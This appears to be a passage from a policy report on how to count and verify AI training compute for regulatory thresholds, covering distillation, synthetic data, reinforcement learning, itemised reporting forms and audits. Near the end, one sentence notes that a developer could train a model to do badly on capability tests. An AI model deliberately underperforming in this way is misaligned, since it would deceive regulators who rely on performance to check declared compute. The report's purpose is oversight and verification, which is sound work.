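The original model took about 80,000 times as many. A convention can be approximate here if it is strict about activities that could grow as large as AlphaGo Zero's search.

### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

Few developers publish this share, and the best figures from 2025 are partly guesswork. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 probably used less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, though it isn't certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o. It puts the figure for R1-Zero at a fifth of the compute used to pre-train its base model. Erben and colleagues report 20% for the related model R1, but as a share of the whole budget.

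Those last two figures are fractions of different totals. If DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training, a fifth of pre-training is 6.6 × 10²³, while a fifth of the whole budget is about 8.3 × 10²³. Similarly, Model M's reinforcement learning is a third of its pre-training and a quarter of the two combined. A convention should require developers to report operations and leave percentages to the reader.

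Epoch AI also estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. If reinforcement learning started at 10% of pre-training compute, one tenfold increase would make the two equal. That pace can't last, because once reinforcement learning uses most of a company's compute, it can grow only as fast as the company's supply of chips. But the published shares describe models from 2024 and early 2025, so they probably understate reinforcement learning's share in the leading models of 2026. Heim and Koessler's earlier proposal to count only pre-training no longer looks workable.

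Even a complete count of training compute may understate what reinforcement learning contributes. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, though part of the gain came from o1 spending more time on each answer. Epoch AI argues that spending the reinforcement learning compute on more pre-training instead would have made almost no difference. A convention could give reinforcement learning operations extra weight, but the right weight would depend on the strength of the base model and on the task, and nobody has measured it well enough to include in a standard.

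### Merged, averaged and initialised models

Two models with the same design can be merged by averaging their parameters. This takes almost no computation, so the count consists mainly of the operations that trained the models beforehand. Counting these is simplest when the developer averages several saved copies, or checkpoints, from one run. Each checkpoint continues from the one before, so adding up their totals would count the early training repeatedly. If Model M's developer averaged five checkpoints from the end of pre-training, the total would still be about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, not five times that. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the operations each checkpoint added.

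Models that share only part of their history are harder. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, makes ten copies, trains each copy on different data with another 5 × 10²⁴, and combines them. Each copy then has 9 × 10²⁴ operations behind it. There are three possible totals:

- *Add the totals of all ten copies.* This gives 9 × 10²⁵, with the base model counted ten times.
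- *Count each operation once.* The base model and the ten separate training runs come to 5.4 × 10²⁵, which is what the chips performed.
- *Count only the largest constituent.* This gives 9 × 10²⁴, below the European threshold.

Erben and colleagues recommend the second method for merged models, but the third for what they call bootstrapped models, which are initialised from existing parameters or use them as the experts in a mixture-of-experts design. They argue that a bootstrapped model mostly draws on abilities the models it was built from already have, so ten models trained with 10²⁵ operations each shouldn't count as one trained with 10²⁶.

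They recognise that developers could use this rule to hide operations by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. In the example, the rule would leave five sixths of the operations uncounted. They have seen no evidence that developers do this or that it would be an efficient way to train, and they would reconsider the rule if that changed.

A more immediate problem is that the rule makes the total depend on how the developer combines the models. Averaging the parameters of the same ten copies gives 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations, while making each copy an expert in a larger model gives 9 × 10²⁴ plus any further training. Erben and colleagues count every unique operation in merged models, even though they accept that these models also gain less ability than the combined compute would suggest. For models that handle both text and images, they add the compute of separately trained parts.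 A text model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and joined to an image model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ would therefore total 1.1 × 10²⁵, but only 8 × 10²⁴ if the developer could describe the result as bootstrapped.

In all of these cases, the Commission counts the compute that trained any parameters a developer merges, averages or uses for initialisation. It doesn't say how to treat a shared base model, but the sensible reading is to count it once. An international convention should adopt that method and state it explicitly. The resulting total may overstate a merged model's ability, and Erben and colleagues fear this could discourage merging, which is a useful technique. A regulator can correct for the overstatement using the separate lines, whereas the largest-constituent rule would remove the information needed to do so.

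Some systems keep their models separate and send each request to the most suitable one. Erben and colleagues don't add up the training compute of these models, because combining models in this way changes no parameters.

### Abandoned runs

Model M's developer used 10²⁵ operations on runs it abandoned. This equals the European threshold, but most counting rules would exclude it. The Commission excludes compute that contributes to a model only through lessons learnt by humans, such as compute used for exploratory research and failed experiments. Erben and colleagues compare these lessons to the findings of earlier research, which developers also use in every new model without counting the compute behind them. The Frontier Model Forum also excludes discarded versions.

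Casper and colleagues also apply their rule of counting everything to abandoned runs, because leaving these out could hide a large part of development. They acknowledge that research doesn't always belong to one project. If a company tests a new method in one experiment and then uses it in five models, counting the full experiment for each model would inflate the totals, and any way of dividing it among the models would be arbitrary.

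Excluding abandoned runs is right for a total meant to reflect what went into a model. If two companies train identical models, one in a single attempt and the other in three, the company that needed three shouldn't cross a threshold because of bad luck. Counting failures would also give companies a reason to test less before a large run. But the exclusion should apply only if nothing except knowledge passes from the abandoned run to the final model, a strict condition that the Commission's wording nearly supplies. If the developer merges in the abandoned model's parameters or trains the final model on its outputs, the abandoned run's compute should count toward the total.

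When a failed run resumes from a checkpoint, its compute has to be divided. If training goes wrong after 80% of the planned tokens and the developer returns to the checkpoint at 60%, the first 60% belongs to the final model and only the next 20% is abandoned.

The phrase "by humans" in the Commission's exclusion may cause problems. Software can already run many small experiments and choose the settings for the next training run without a person studying the results. Read literally, the exclusion doesn't cover those experiments, although they contribute in the same way as ones that an engineer reviews. The rule would be clearer if it depended on what passed from the experiments to the final model rather than on whether a person learnt from them.

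Chip logs include abandoned runs, so an inspector working from a cluster's total chip-hours will find more operations than the developer declared. Model M's account should therefore list the 10²⁵ operations from abandoned runs on a separate line, even where a law excludes them from the total.

### Training only for safety

Casper and colleagues propose an exemption for risk reduction, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a compute threshold doesn't discourage this work. Because companies may present ordinary improvements as safety work, they would require a justification that an auditor could check, showing that the activity didn't also make the model more capable.

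Operations used for safety would often be hard to separate from those used for capability. A single round of reinforcement learning may reward a model for solving problems, following instructions and refusing dangerous requests in the same batch, so any division would depend on the developer's judgement. Erben and colleagues also object that safety techniques can make a model more capable.

The Commission's guidelines for the AI Act include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. This mostly rules out the argument that training a model to refuse requests should be excluded because its purpose is not to enhance capabilities, the purpose mentioned in the Act's preamble. The guidelines exclude evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, as long as this work is purely diagnostic.

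Exempting safety training would probably achieve little. All the fine-tuning of the largest Llama 3 model used about 1% as much compute as its pre-training, and training for refusals would normally be only part of such a stage. A developer is unlikely to drop that training to lower the total by less than 1%. The exemption could be abused on a much larger scale, because reinforcement learning accounts for a quarter or more of some models' compute and a company could label much of it as safety work. Counting all training that changes the parameters, and leaving out tests that don't, would avoid that risk with almost no harm to safety.

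## Counting synthetic data and distillation

When a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, part of the new model's ability comes from the operations that went into the older one. The Frontier Model Forum notes in a separate brief on distillation that developers may do this, for instance, to make smaller and more efficient versions of their own leading models. Model M's total can vary by more than a factor of four depending on which of the older model's operations a rule includes.

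### Three separate costs

Model M's developer used a teacher with 600 billion active parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens. The teacher wrote 20 trillion tokens of text. The developer kept the best 5 trillion and made them part of the 40 trillion tokens used to pre-train Model M. This involved three costs:

- *Training the teacher:* 6 × (600 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- *Running the teacher to generate text:* 2 × (600 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP
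- *Training the student, Model M:* 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including 7.5 × 10²⁴ for the teacher's 5 trillion tokens

Erben and colleagues point out that text written by people is much simpler to account for, because the only compute to count is that used to train the student.

Distillation in the narrow sense trains a student model on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 6%. A student can learn more per token from these probabilities, called soft labels, than from ordinary text, because they show how plausible the alternatives were and ordinary text contains only the word that came next.

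Producing soft labels requires a forward pass of the teacher over every token the student trains on. Each token takes two FLOP per active parameter of the teacher, while training takes six per active parameter of the student. If the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters as the student, running it takes more compute than training the student.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 17 billion active parameters, and its teacher, Behemoth, has 288 billion. Training Maverick takes about 100 billion FLOP per token, and running Behemoth takes about 580 billion. Meta avoided most of the extra compute by taking Maverick's soft labels from forward passes it was already running to train Behemoth. Those forward passes therefore helped train both models, and a convention would have to specify whether to count them toward one model's total or both.

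Generating synthetic data can also use a large share of a project's compute. Epoch AI estimates that for Microsoft's phi-4, generation took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, though Epoch calls this a relatively extreme case. Epoch's estimates of training compute exclude data generation, so its totals for such models are lower than they would be under the European rule for the 10²⁵ threshold.

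Training a student model can take far less compute than training its teacher. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train.

### What the European guidelines include

For the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, the European Commission counts the forward passes used to generate synthetic data that the public can't access, even for discarded samples. Model M's total is therefore 6 × 10²⁵ + 2.4 × 10²⁵ = 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting only the 5 trillion tokens the developer kept would give a total of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

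Developers don't have to count the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation, so Model M's total excludes its teacher's 1.8 × 10²⁶ training operations. They can also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data.

It is sensible to exclude the compute used to generate public synthetic text when a developer happens to collect that text from the web. But the exclusion also applies when a developer publishes its own synthetic data. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model and 2 × 10²⁴ to generate text for it. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ if the text stays private and 9 × 10²⁴ if the company publishes it, so publication takes the model below the threshold. Companies have some reason not to publish, because competitors could then use the text. A better rule would count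 the compute a developer used to generate text for its own model, whether or not it later published the text.

Some summaries of the guidelines describe the rule on teacher models differently. The law firm DLA Piper writes that the compute count for a distilled version of a model above 10²³ FLOP must include the operations used to create the original. But the annex to the guidelines excludes those operations even from the cumulative total. It would be odd to include them in the narrower total for the 10²³ threshold, which covers only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

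DLA Piper applies the same statement to quantised models, which store an existing model's parameters at lower precision. The statement makes more sense for these models because the original training produced their parameters. It also makes sense for students that start from some of their teacher's parameters, as DistilBERT did. The annex includes the compute used to produce parameters for initialisation, and the exclusion for teachers shouldn't override that.

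The annex doesn't mention soft labels, but the forward passes that produce them probably count, because developers must generally include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the exclusion covers only the teacher's training. The same rule should cover newer kinds of synthetic material. According to Epoch AI, the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to create practice environments with tools, tasks and marking criteria. The annex's paragraph on synthetic data fits such environments poorly, since a model may learn by acting in them rather than by reading them as text.

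### What the other rules include

Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to train the teacher or to generate reusable synthetic data. A developer can store this data and use it to train quite different models, so they compare generating it to assembling a data set. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble explicitly lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Their proposal is therefore hard to reconcile with the law, and the Commission didn't adopt it.

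The study would count the teacher's forward passes when it supplies soft labels, on the basis that this computation is specific to the student. That is true when the student writes the text and the teacher then assesses each token, but not when the teacher labels a fixed collection of text, because the developer can store those labels and reuse them for any student with the same set of tokens. Stored labels should be excluded under the study's own test, which is whether the training material depends on the student's current state.

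The distinction could also produce different counts for the same forward passes, because a teacher calculates probabilities whenever it writes text. If Model M's developer had saved and used these probabilities for the 5 trillion tokens it kept, at least 6 × 10²⁴ operations would have counted under the study's rule. Because the developer used only the text, none do. The Commission's approach avoids this problem by treating text and soft labels alike.

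Casper and colleagues would count the compute for all three, unless the teacher was already openly available. They wrote when the Commission's guidelines were still a draft, which they described as counting teachers used in distillation. The final guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

The table shows how the rules apply to Model M's pre-training, assuming that neither the teacher nor its text is public. Reinforcement learning would add to these totals.

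| Rule | Teacher's training | Generating the text | Model M's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 10²⁵ threshold | Excluded | Included, with discarded samples | 8.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Erben and colleagues | Excluded | Excluded for reusable text | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Frontier Model Forum | Not addressed | Not addressed | 6 × 10²⁵ if the developer adds neither |
| California and New York | Not addressed in the definition | Not addressed in the definition | 6 × 10²⁵ on a narrow reading |
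| Casper and colleagues | Included | Included | 2.64 × 10²⁶ |

Only the rule proposed by Casper and colleagues puts Model M above 10²⁶.

### New York's separate class for distilled models

As first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) made distilled models a separate class of frontier model. A distilled model qualified if its teacher had used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute, and its own compute had cost more than $5 million. At the low rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, $5 million would buy about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. The bill thus set a much lower threshold for students of very large models, without adding the teacher's operations to the student's total.

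The definition of distillation covered training a smaller model on a larger model's text or using the larger model in other ways, but only if the smaller model had "similar or equivalent capabilities". *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, asks how often a company would spend over $5 million on a distilled model that met this condition. The condition would have been hard to apply, because the smaller model is often somewhat weaker and a developer could argue that it didn't qualify. It also couldn't have been checked until the finished model was tested.

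The bill's duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. A company that spent $10 million distilling another company's model could have produced a frontier model without taking on any of those duties.

Cooley reports that the amendments removed this class. The amended New York State Senate text keeps only the 10²⁶ threshold, so a student model will be covered only if its own training compute exceeds that threshold, however large its teacher was.

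### Testing the distillation loophole on DeepSeek

A company can train a large teacher model, use its outputs to train a student with few operations, and declare only the student's operations. Casper and colleagues call this the "distillation loophole". As an example, they argue that DeepSeek-V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million makes the project look far cheaper than it was, because it leaves out the training of R1, the reasoning model that served as V3's teacher.

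DeepSeek's technical report on V3 confirms that an internal version of R1 generated reasoning examples for V3's fine-tuning. The examples seem to have been valuable, because when DeepSeek tested the method on an older model, V2.5, its score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%. The report puts V3's training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding earlier research and experiments.

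In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that R1 cost $294,000, based on about 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each. This covers R1, its forerunner R1-Zero and the creation of training data, but not preparatory experiments on smaller models. Adding R1's cost to V3's budget would raise it by about 5%, to $5.87 million.

The effect on V3's operations is also small. At the average speed of V3's pre-training, 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, R1's chip-hours would come to about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP:

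(147,000 × 3,600) × (3.4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The true figure is probably lower, because generating rollouts uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI's estimate for R1-Zero would be about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which appears too high given the published chip-hours. Even so, adding it to V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would give about 4 × 10²⁴, well below the European threshold.

R1 added so little because DeepSeek built it on V3's own base model. Carelessly applying full attribution would count the base model's pre-training twice, once for V3 and again as part of its teacher, for a total of about 6.8 × 10²⁴. As with merged models, the shared operations should count only once. However, the technical report doesn't specify which base model the internal version of R1 used. If it was a different one, that model's pre-training would have to be added.

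V3 is therefore a weak example of the loophole. As far as the published figures show, leaving out R1 did not hide a large cost. The research and experiments that DeepSeek openly excluded may have cost much more.

The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 are better evidence. DeepSeek made one of them by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. The resulting model scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. A Qwen model of the same size scored 47.0% when DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning to it directly.

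If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek used each one twice, the fine-tuning took

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (800,000 × 5,000 × 2) ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

Pre-training Qwen2.5-32B took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, more than 2,000 times as many as fine-tuning it on R1's examples. Generating the examples that DeepSeek kept would have taken R1 only about 3 × 10²⁰, so counting generation as well as training would barely change the student's total, although the examples greatly improved its mathematical ability. Adding the training of R1 and its base model would roughly double the total, to about 7 × 10²⁴, still below 10²⁵.

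DeepSeek's models show that distillation can make a student more capable than its operation count suggests. None of them crosses a legal threshold because of distillation, but Model M could. In California, a company that trained both Model M and its teacher would be a frontier developer because of the teacher. But on a narrow reading Model M wouldn't be a frontier model, so the company wouldn't have to publish the report that Cooley describes for each new frontier model. If another company had trained Model M on text bought from the teacher's developer, that company would have none of a frontier developer's duties.

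### Objections to counting the teacher's training

One teacher model can be used to train many student models. If ten companies each added the same teacher's 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations to their totals, they would together report 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations, although only 1.8 × 10²⁶ took place. That would be a serious error in an estimate of a country's total compute use. It matters less for a threshold that applies to one model at a time, because how much a student learns from its teacher doesn't depend on how many other students the teacher has.

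A greater problem is that a student doesn't acquire all of its teacher's abilities. Suppose a company trains a billion-parameter model for phones on a trillion tokens written by Model M's teacher. The student's own training takes 6 × 10²¹ operations. Adding the teacher's training would bring the total to more than 1.8 × 10²⁶, about 30,000 times as many, and put the phone model above every threshold now in law. The model would probably still be much weaker than models trained directly with 10²⁵ operations, so this way of counting would be useless for identifying the most advanced models.

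Outside users may also not know how many operations went into training a teacher. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a data set of rated model answers that was made using 17 models. Many were closed models whose developers had not disclosed their training compute. A company that trained on UltraFeedback could hardly calculate the total compute behind the data set.

Casper and colleagues would allow estimates in such cases, based on what the company knows about the provider and on the market price of compute. They would also set a separate threshold for money spent, because a company knows exactly what it paid for access to a model even when it doesn't know how many operations were involved. But that payment may be very small compared with the cost of training the teacher model.

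The difficulty is smaller for the operations used to generate text. Suppose a developer buys a trillion tokens from a closed model that could have anywhere from 50 to 400 billion active parameters. Generating them took between 1 × 10²³ and 8 × 10²³ operations. For a student with a total near 10²⁵, the difference is about 7% of the total, well within the Commission's 30% margin. However, Erben and colleagues note that a seller might keep one sample in ten or one in a hundred, so the number of tokens in a finished data set doesn't determine how much compute went into it. A convention should require sellers to state how many tokens they generated, including those they discarded, and with which model.

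Erben and colleagues observe that it is difficult to tell from inspecting a data set whether it contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. Web pages already contain text from many models, and no developer could trace all of it. But a developer that deliberately generates or buys training text has chip logs or invoices, and its staff know where the text came from. The difficulty of detection therefore justifies exempting text collected from the web without knowledge of its origin, but not text that a developer generated or bought.

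Erben and colleagues also warn against a rule that treats companies differently depending on whether they generate synthetic data themselves or buy it. A convention that counted only operations on the developer's own chips would give companies a reason to buy synthetic data. The Commission's rule mostly avoids this problem because it depends on whether the data are public rather than on who generated them.

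### Full attribution, a share or a flag

Full attribution brings Model M's total to 2.64 × 10²⁶ operations. It gives companies no reason to move operations from the student to the teacher, but it puts the phone model in the same class as Model M. It also needs a rule on how far back to count, because the teacher may itself have been trained with a teacher.

Accountants spread the cost of a machine over the goods it produces, and a convention could do the same with a teacher. Split equally among ten students, the teacher's training adds 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to each. Model M's total would be

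(6 × 10²⁵) + (2.4 × 10²⁵) + (1.8 × 10²⁵) = 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is just above the American threshold. With twelve students, each share would be 1.5 × 10²⁵ and Model M's total would be 9.9 × 10²⁵, just below it. A company could avoid the threshold by training two more students, however small. Model M's total would also change after its release whenever the teacher was used to train another student.

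A share based on the text each student received would be harder to manipulate with tiny students. If the teacher generated 1,000 trillion tokens over its lifetime, including answers to ordinary customers, the 20 trillion for Model M would be 2% of the total, so Model M would count 2% of the teacher's training compute, or 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. But nobody would know the lifetime total when Model M's developer had to declare its count. More fundamentally, any share makes Model M's total depend on how else the teacher is used, which has no effect on what Model M can do.

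The better solution is to include generation in the student's total, state the teacher's training compute separately, and flag that the model had a teacher. Model M's developer would declare 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and generation. On a separate line, it would name the teacher, give the 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations used to train it and the source of that figure, and record that the teacher generated 20 trillion tokens, of which 5 trillion were used to train Model M. If the developer didn't know the teacher's total, it would still name the teacher but write "unknown", and a regulator could ask the teacher's developer.

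Each government could then decide how to respond to a flag. One that preferred full attribution could add the lines together. Another could revive the idea, from New York's first bill, of a lower threshold for students of very large models, but define the threshold in operations and drop the test of similar capabilities. For example, it could examine any student trained with more than 10²⁵ operations whose teacher used more than 10²⁶. That rule would cover Model M but not the phone model.

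The flag shouldn't depend on a minimum number of operations. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student gained much of its mathematical ability from fine-tuning that took less than a thousandth as many operations as its pre-training, so an exemption for small amounts of distillation would miss such models. A lower threshold for students might also miss them, and a regulator would then have to find them by testing their abilities. The flag depends on honest reporting, which is least likely from a company that distilled another developer's model without permission.

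## Adding up the lines and checking a declared total

Model M's lines add up to four different totals, depending on the counting boundary. The table gives each activity in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Activity | Parameter updates only | With rollouts | EU, 10²⁵ threshold | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning, training passes | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
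| Reinforcement learning, rollouts | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Teacher's generation of text | – | – | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Recomputation | – | – | – | 2 |
| Abandoned runs | – | – | – | 1 |
| Training of the teacher | – | – | – | 18 |
| **Total** | **7.5** | **8** | **10.4** | **31.4** |

Erben and colleagues would reach the second total, 8 × 10²⁵. California's definition, which names reinforcement learning but not synthetic data, can also fairly be read to give this total. Casper and colleagues would count nearly all the compute the project used, which gives the last total, 3.14 × 10²⁶.

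A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP falls between the second total and the European one, so Model M is probably not a frontier model in California. If the EU raised its threshold to 10²⁶ and kept its present boundary, Model M would exceed the new threshold by 4%.

The largest total is about four times the smallest, a much wider spread than the EU's 30% margin for error. Better measurement wouldn't narrow it, because the uncertainty is about what to count. Most of the spread comes from the line for the teacher's training, without which the largest total would be only 1.8 times the smallest.

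The margin can also hide the omission of a whole line. If the developer declares 8 × 10²⁵, a 30% margin extends to exactly 1.04 × 10²⁶. An authority that received only that number couldn't tell whether the developer had left out the teacher's text or had counted it and estimated a little low.

### One set of lines, several totals

The developer reports an itemised account, and each authority adds up the lines its own law includes. Companies already use one set of books in a similar way, to calculate one profit for their shareholders and another for the tax office. Nobody has to decide which is the true profit, but people do have to agree on what each entry means.

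CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, compares accounting for compute with accounting for money. American companies can combine all their income and spending from several banks in one system because they follow Generally Accepted Accounting Principles. Compute has no such standard, so auditors struggle to compare records, in some cases even between divisions of one company. CSET suggests that cloud companies issue usage reports in a standard format, so that a developer renting chips from several of them could add up its use.

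An itemised account works only if the developer lists activities separately wherever two rules treat them differently. If Model M's developer reported reinforcement learning as one line of 2 × 10²⁵, nobody could subtract the rollouts. The authorities also need common rules on what counts as one operation and how to estimate each line. Otherwise, two developers' lines would be no more comparable than their totals are now.

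Casper and colleagues propose six entries for each activity in data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning and testing. The developer describes the activity and its purpose, explains any reliance on open resources, and justifies any claim that the work only reduced risk. It then defends its estimates, shows the calculation, and gives the final cost and compute. Casper and colleagues compare this with the reports companies file with financial regulators. Such reports help officials spot problems and give companies a reason to check their own figures first.

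The cost entry is worth keeping even under a law that has only a compute threshold, because a developer that bought text at least has the invoice. Cost and compute also may not rise together, since text written by a model takes a lot of compute but costs much less than text written by people, which takes none. Casper and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks, the extra work and the risk of passing sensitive information to regulators.

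### Small items and the 20% rule

A full account could have hundreds of lines. Erben and colleagues would let a developer leave out items that together make up less than 20% of the total, and would accept the developer's certificate that the omitted items stay below that limit. They argue that thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart, so even mistaking a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for one of 4 × 10²⁵ would matter little.

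That argument is weak for a model close to a threshold. Under the European boundary, Model M's reinforcement learning takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations including rollouts, or 19% of the total. The developer could leave out the entire stage and report 8.4 × 10²⁵, which is below 10²⁶. Under the boundary that Erben and colleagues prefer, the same stage is 25% of a smaller total, so the developer would have to itemise at least part of it.

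The study doesn't make entirely clear whether unlisted operations are left out of the total or only out of the detailed records. It adds that a regulator may ask for any technique to be "explicitly counted", which suggests that the others are left out of the total. A better rule would let the developer combine small activities in one line with a rough figure and include that line in the total. This would save nearly as much paperwork as leaving them out. Reinforcement learning and distillation should have their own lines whatever their size, because both can improve a model far more than their operation counts suggest.

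### A one-page form

The form below combines Casper and colleagues' entries with the figures needed to check them. The developer would complete the middle part once for each activity; the example shows Model M's pre-training. The last part of the example assumes that the developer did all the work on its own cluster, including generating text with the teacher.

| Field | Model M's entry |
|---|---|
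| **For the model** | |
| 1. Model, date, edition of the counting rules | Model M, at release, first edition |
| 2. Developer, and any affiliates or partners that did part of the work | One company, no partners |
| 3. Models it started from or learned from, with their totals and the source | Teacher, 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, own records |
| 4. Small activities combined, with a rough total | None |
| **For each activity** | |
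| 5. Activity and purpose | Pre-training |
| 6. Operations and main precision | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, mostly 8-bit |
| 7. Calculation, with assumptions | 6 × 250 billion active parameters × 40 trillion tokens, ignoring attention |
| 8. What passed to the final model: parameters, data, scores or only knowledge | Parameters |
| 9. Open resources used, and any claim that the work only reduced risk | None |
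| 10. Generated data: tokens produced, tokens kept, public or private | 20 trillion, 5 trillion, private |
| 11. Recomputation, outside the figure in field 6 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 12. Chips: type, number, owner and hours | 50,000 AI chips, own cluster, 24 million chip-hours |
| 13. Peak speed with its number format, and utilisation with its kind | 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8 bits; 35%, model FLOP utilisation |
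| 14. Cost | $48 million, at $2 per chip-hour |
| **For the whole project** | |
| 15. All chip-hours used, and the share that no line explains | 74 million, none unexplained |
| 16. Responsible officer and auditor | Names and signatures |

Field 12 has to be specific. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pre-training, scores public disclosures by similar standards. It gives no credit for naming the chips a company generally uses, or for naming the chips without saying how many. Under its criteria, developers should also specify whether their hardware hours cover training alone or testing as well.

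The developer could complete much of the form before training starts. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists the expected dates, the expected FLOP, and the cluster's location, owner and capacity among the things companies could share in advance. Belfield points out that companies already have this information. An authority could then compare the plan with the final account and ask about large changes.

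Some entries, such as the number of active parameters, are trade secrets, so the full form would go to an authority and not to the public.

### Comparing the developer's own figures

The easiest check is to compare the architecture-based estimate in field 7 with the hardware-based one from fields 12 and 13. The size of a gap often indicates the mistake. A factor of about two suggests that the peak speed used was for the wrong number format, an excess of up to a third suggests uncorrected recomputation, and a much larger factor suggests that total parameters were used instead of active ones.

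Erben and colleagues would treat a disagreement of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That limit is too loose for a developer with its own logs. Model M's developer could submit one estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ and another of 6 × 10²⁵, on opposite sides of the European threshold, and still be within it. An authority should ask for an explanation whenever the gap exceeds the permitted error, and accuse the developer of non-compliance only if nobody can explain the gap.

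The comparison catches honest mistakes but not careful fraud, because the developer supplies both sets of figures and can leave the same stage out of each. Erben and colleagues suggest also estimating compute from electricity use, which the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document. An electricity bill is harder to fake than a utilisation figure, but it is mainly evidence of how long the chips ran, not how many operations they performed.

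### Chip-hours and cloud records

Missing stages are easiest to spot in chip-hours. At 35% utilisation, Model M's pre-training took 20 days on the cluster, the training passes of reinforcement learning took 5, and the abandoned runs took 3. At an assumed 10% utilisation for generating text, the rollouts took 6 days and the teacher's text took 28. The cluster was therefore busy for about 62 days.

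If the developer declared only the 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and reinforcement learning, those would account for about 31 days and leave half of the cluster's time unexplained. The teacher's text makes up 23% of the European total but 45% of the cluster's time, so its omission is easier to notice in the cluster's records than in a count of operations.

If the developer rents its chips, an authority can compare its account with the cloud company's billing records. A large set of chips with fast connections between them suggests a training run. Erben and colleagues note that such records give only an upper bound on the size of a run. They are also weaker evidence when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, and a developer could divide its work among several cloud companies. About three quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would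 need other governments' help to demand the records. Erben and colleagues therefore consider a voluntary scheme, in which developers ask for the records themselves and submit them as evidence.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "compute accounting" for checking that declared work explains nearly all the computation on a set of chips. Utilisation is again the hard part, since it can range from below 1% to around 90%. An inspector who wants to leave no room for hidden work has to assume that the declared work ran efficiently, for example at 50%.

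On that assumption, Model M's pre-training needed only 17 million chip-hours, but the developer used 24 million. The other 7 million could have produced another 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the European threshold. The developer hid nothing, but it ran its chips at only 35%. To avoid such false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector estimate what rate is achievable in practice, and perhaps help slower developers reach it.

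Chip-hours also help when several legal entities share the work. One company might train a model halfway and pass it to a second, with each company's total below the threshold. A rule that counts partners as one developer works only if an authority notices the partnership. Field 3 of the form requires the second company to name the model it started from and give that model's total, which should match the first company's account. If the first company's account has no matching figure, or a cloud customer isn't named on any form, the authority has reason to ask questions.

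### Performance, audits and whistleblowers

An authority can use scaling laws to estimate a model's training compute from its performance, and look for models that perform unusually well for their declared total. This needs no confidential data and can also expose a model whose developer never filed an account. Belfield proposes also checking the length of the run and the size of the data set, which should be in proportion to the compute and the expected capability.

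A model that performs surprisingly well for its declared compute may just be the result of a better method. Distillation can also produce such a model, as DeepSeek's small models show, and a declared teacher model would explain the result. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests. Performance is therefore a reason to look more closely at an account, but it can't prove that the total is false. It is also too imprecise to distinguish a total of 8 × 10²⁵ from one of 1.04 × 10²⁶.

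An independent auditor can go further by reading logs, code and invoices that the developer wouldn't hand to a government. For each line, the auditor could trace a sample of entries back to the original records, as financial auditors do with payments. This would catch arithmetic errors, unjustified exemptions and activities recorded on the wrong line. The auditor would have more trouble finding work that left no trace in the records or ran on undisclosed chips.

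Employees may know about such work, since large AI projects involve hundreds of people, and staff at data centres and chip suppliers also see part of the activity. Under the AI Act, the EU's existing whistleblower directive protects people who report violations. Baker and colleagues point out that employees can help without knowing of any violation. For example, an engineer checking her own project's declared figures may notice that a month of work is missing.

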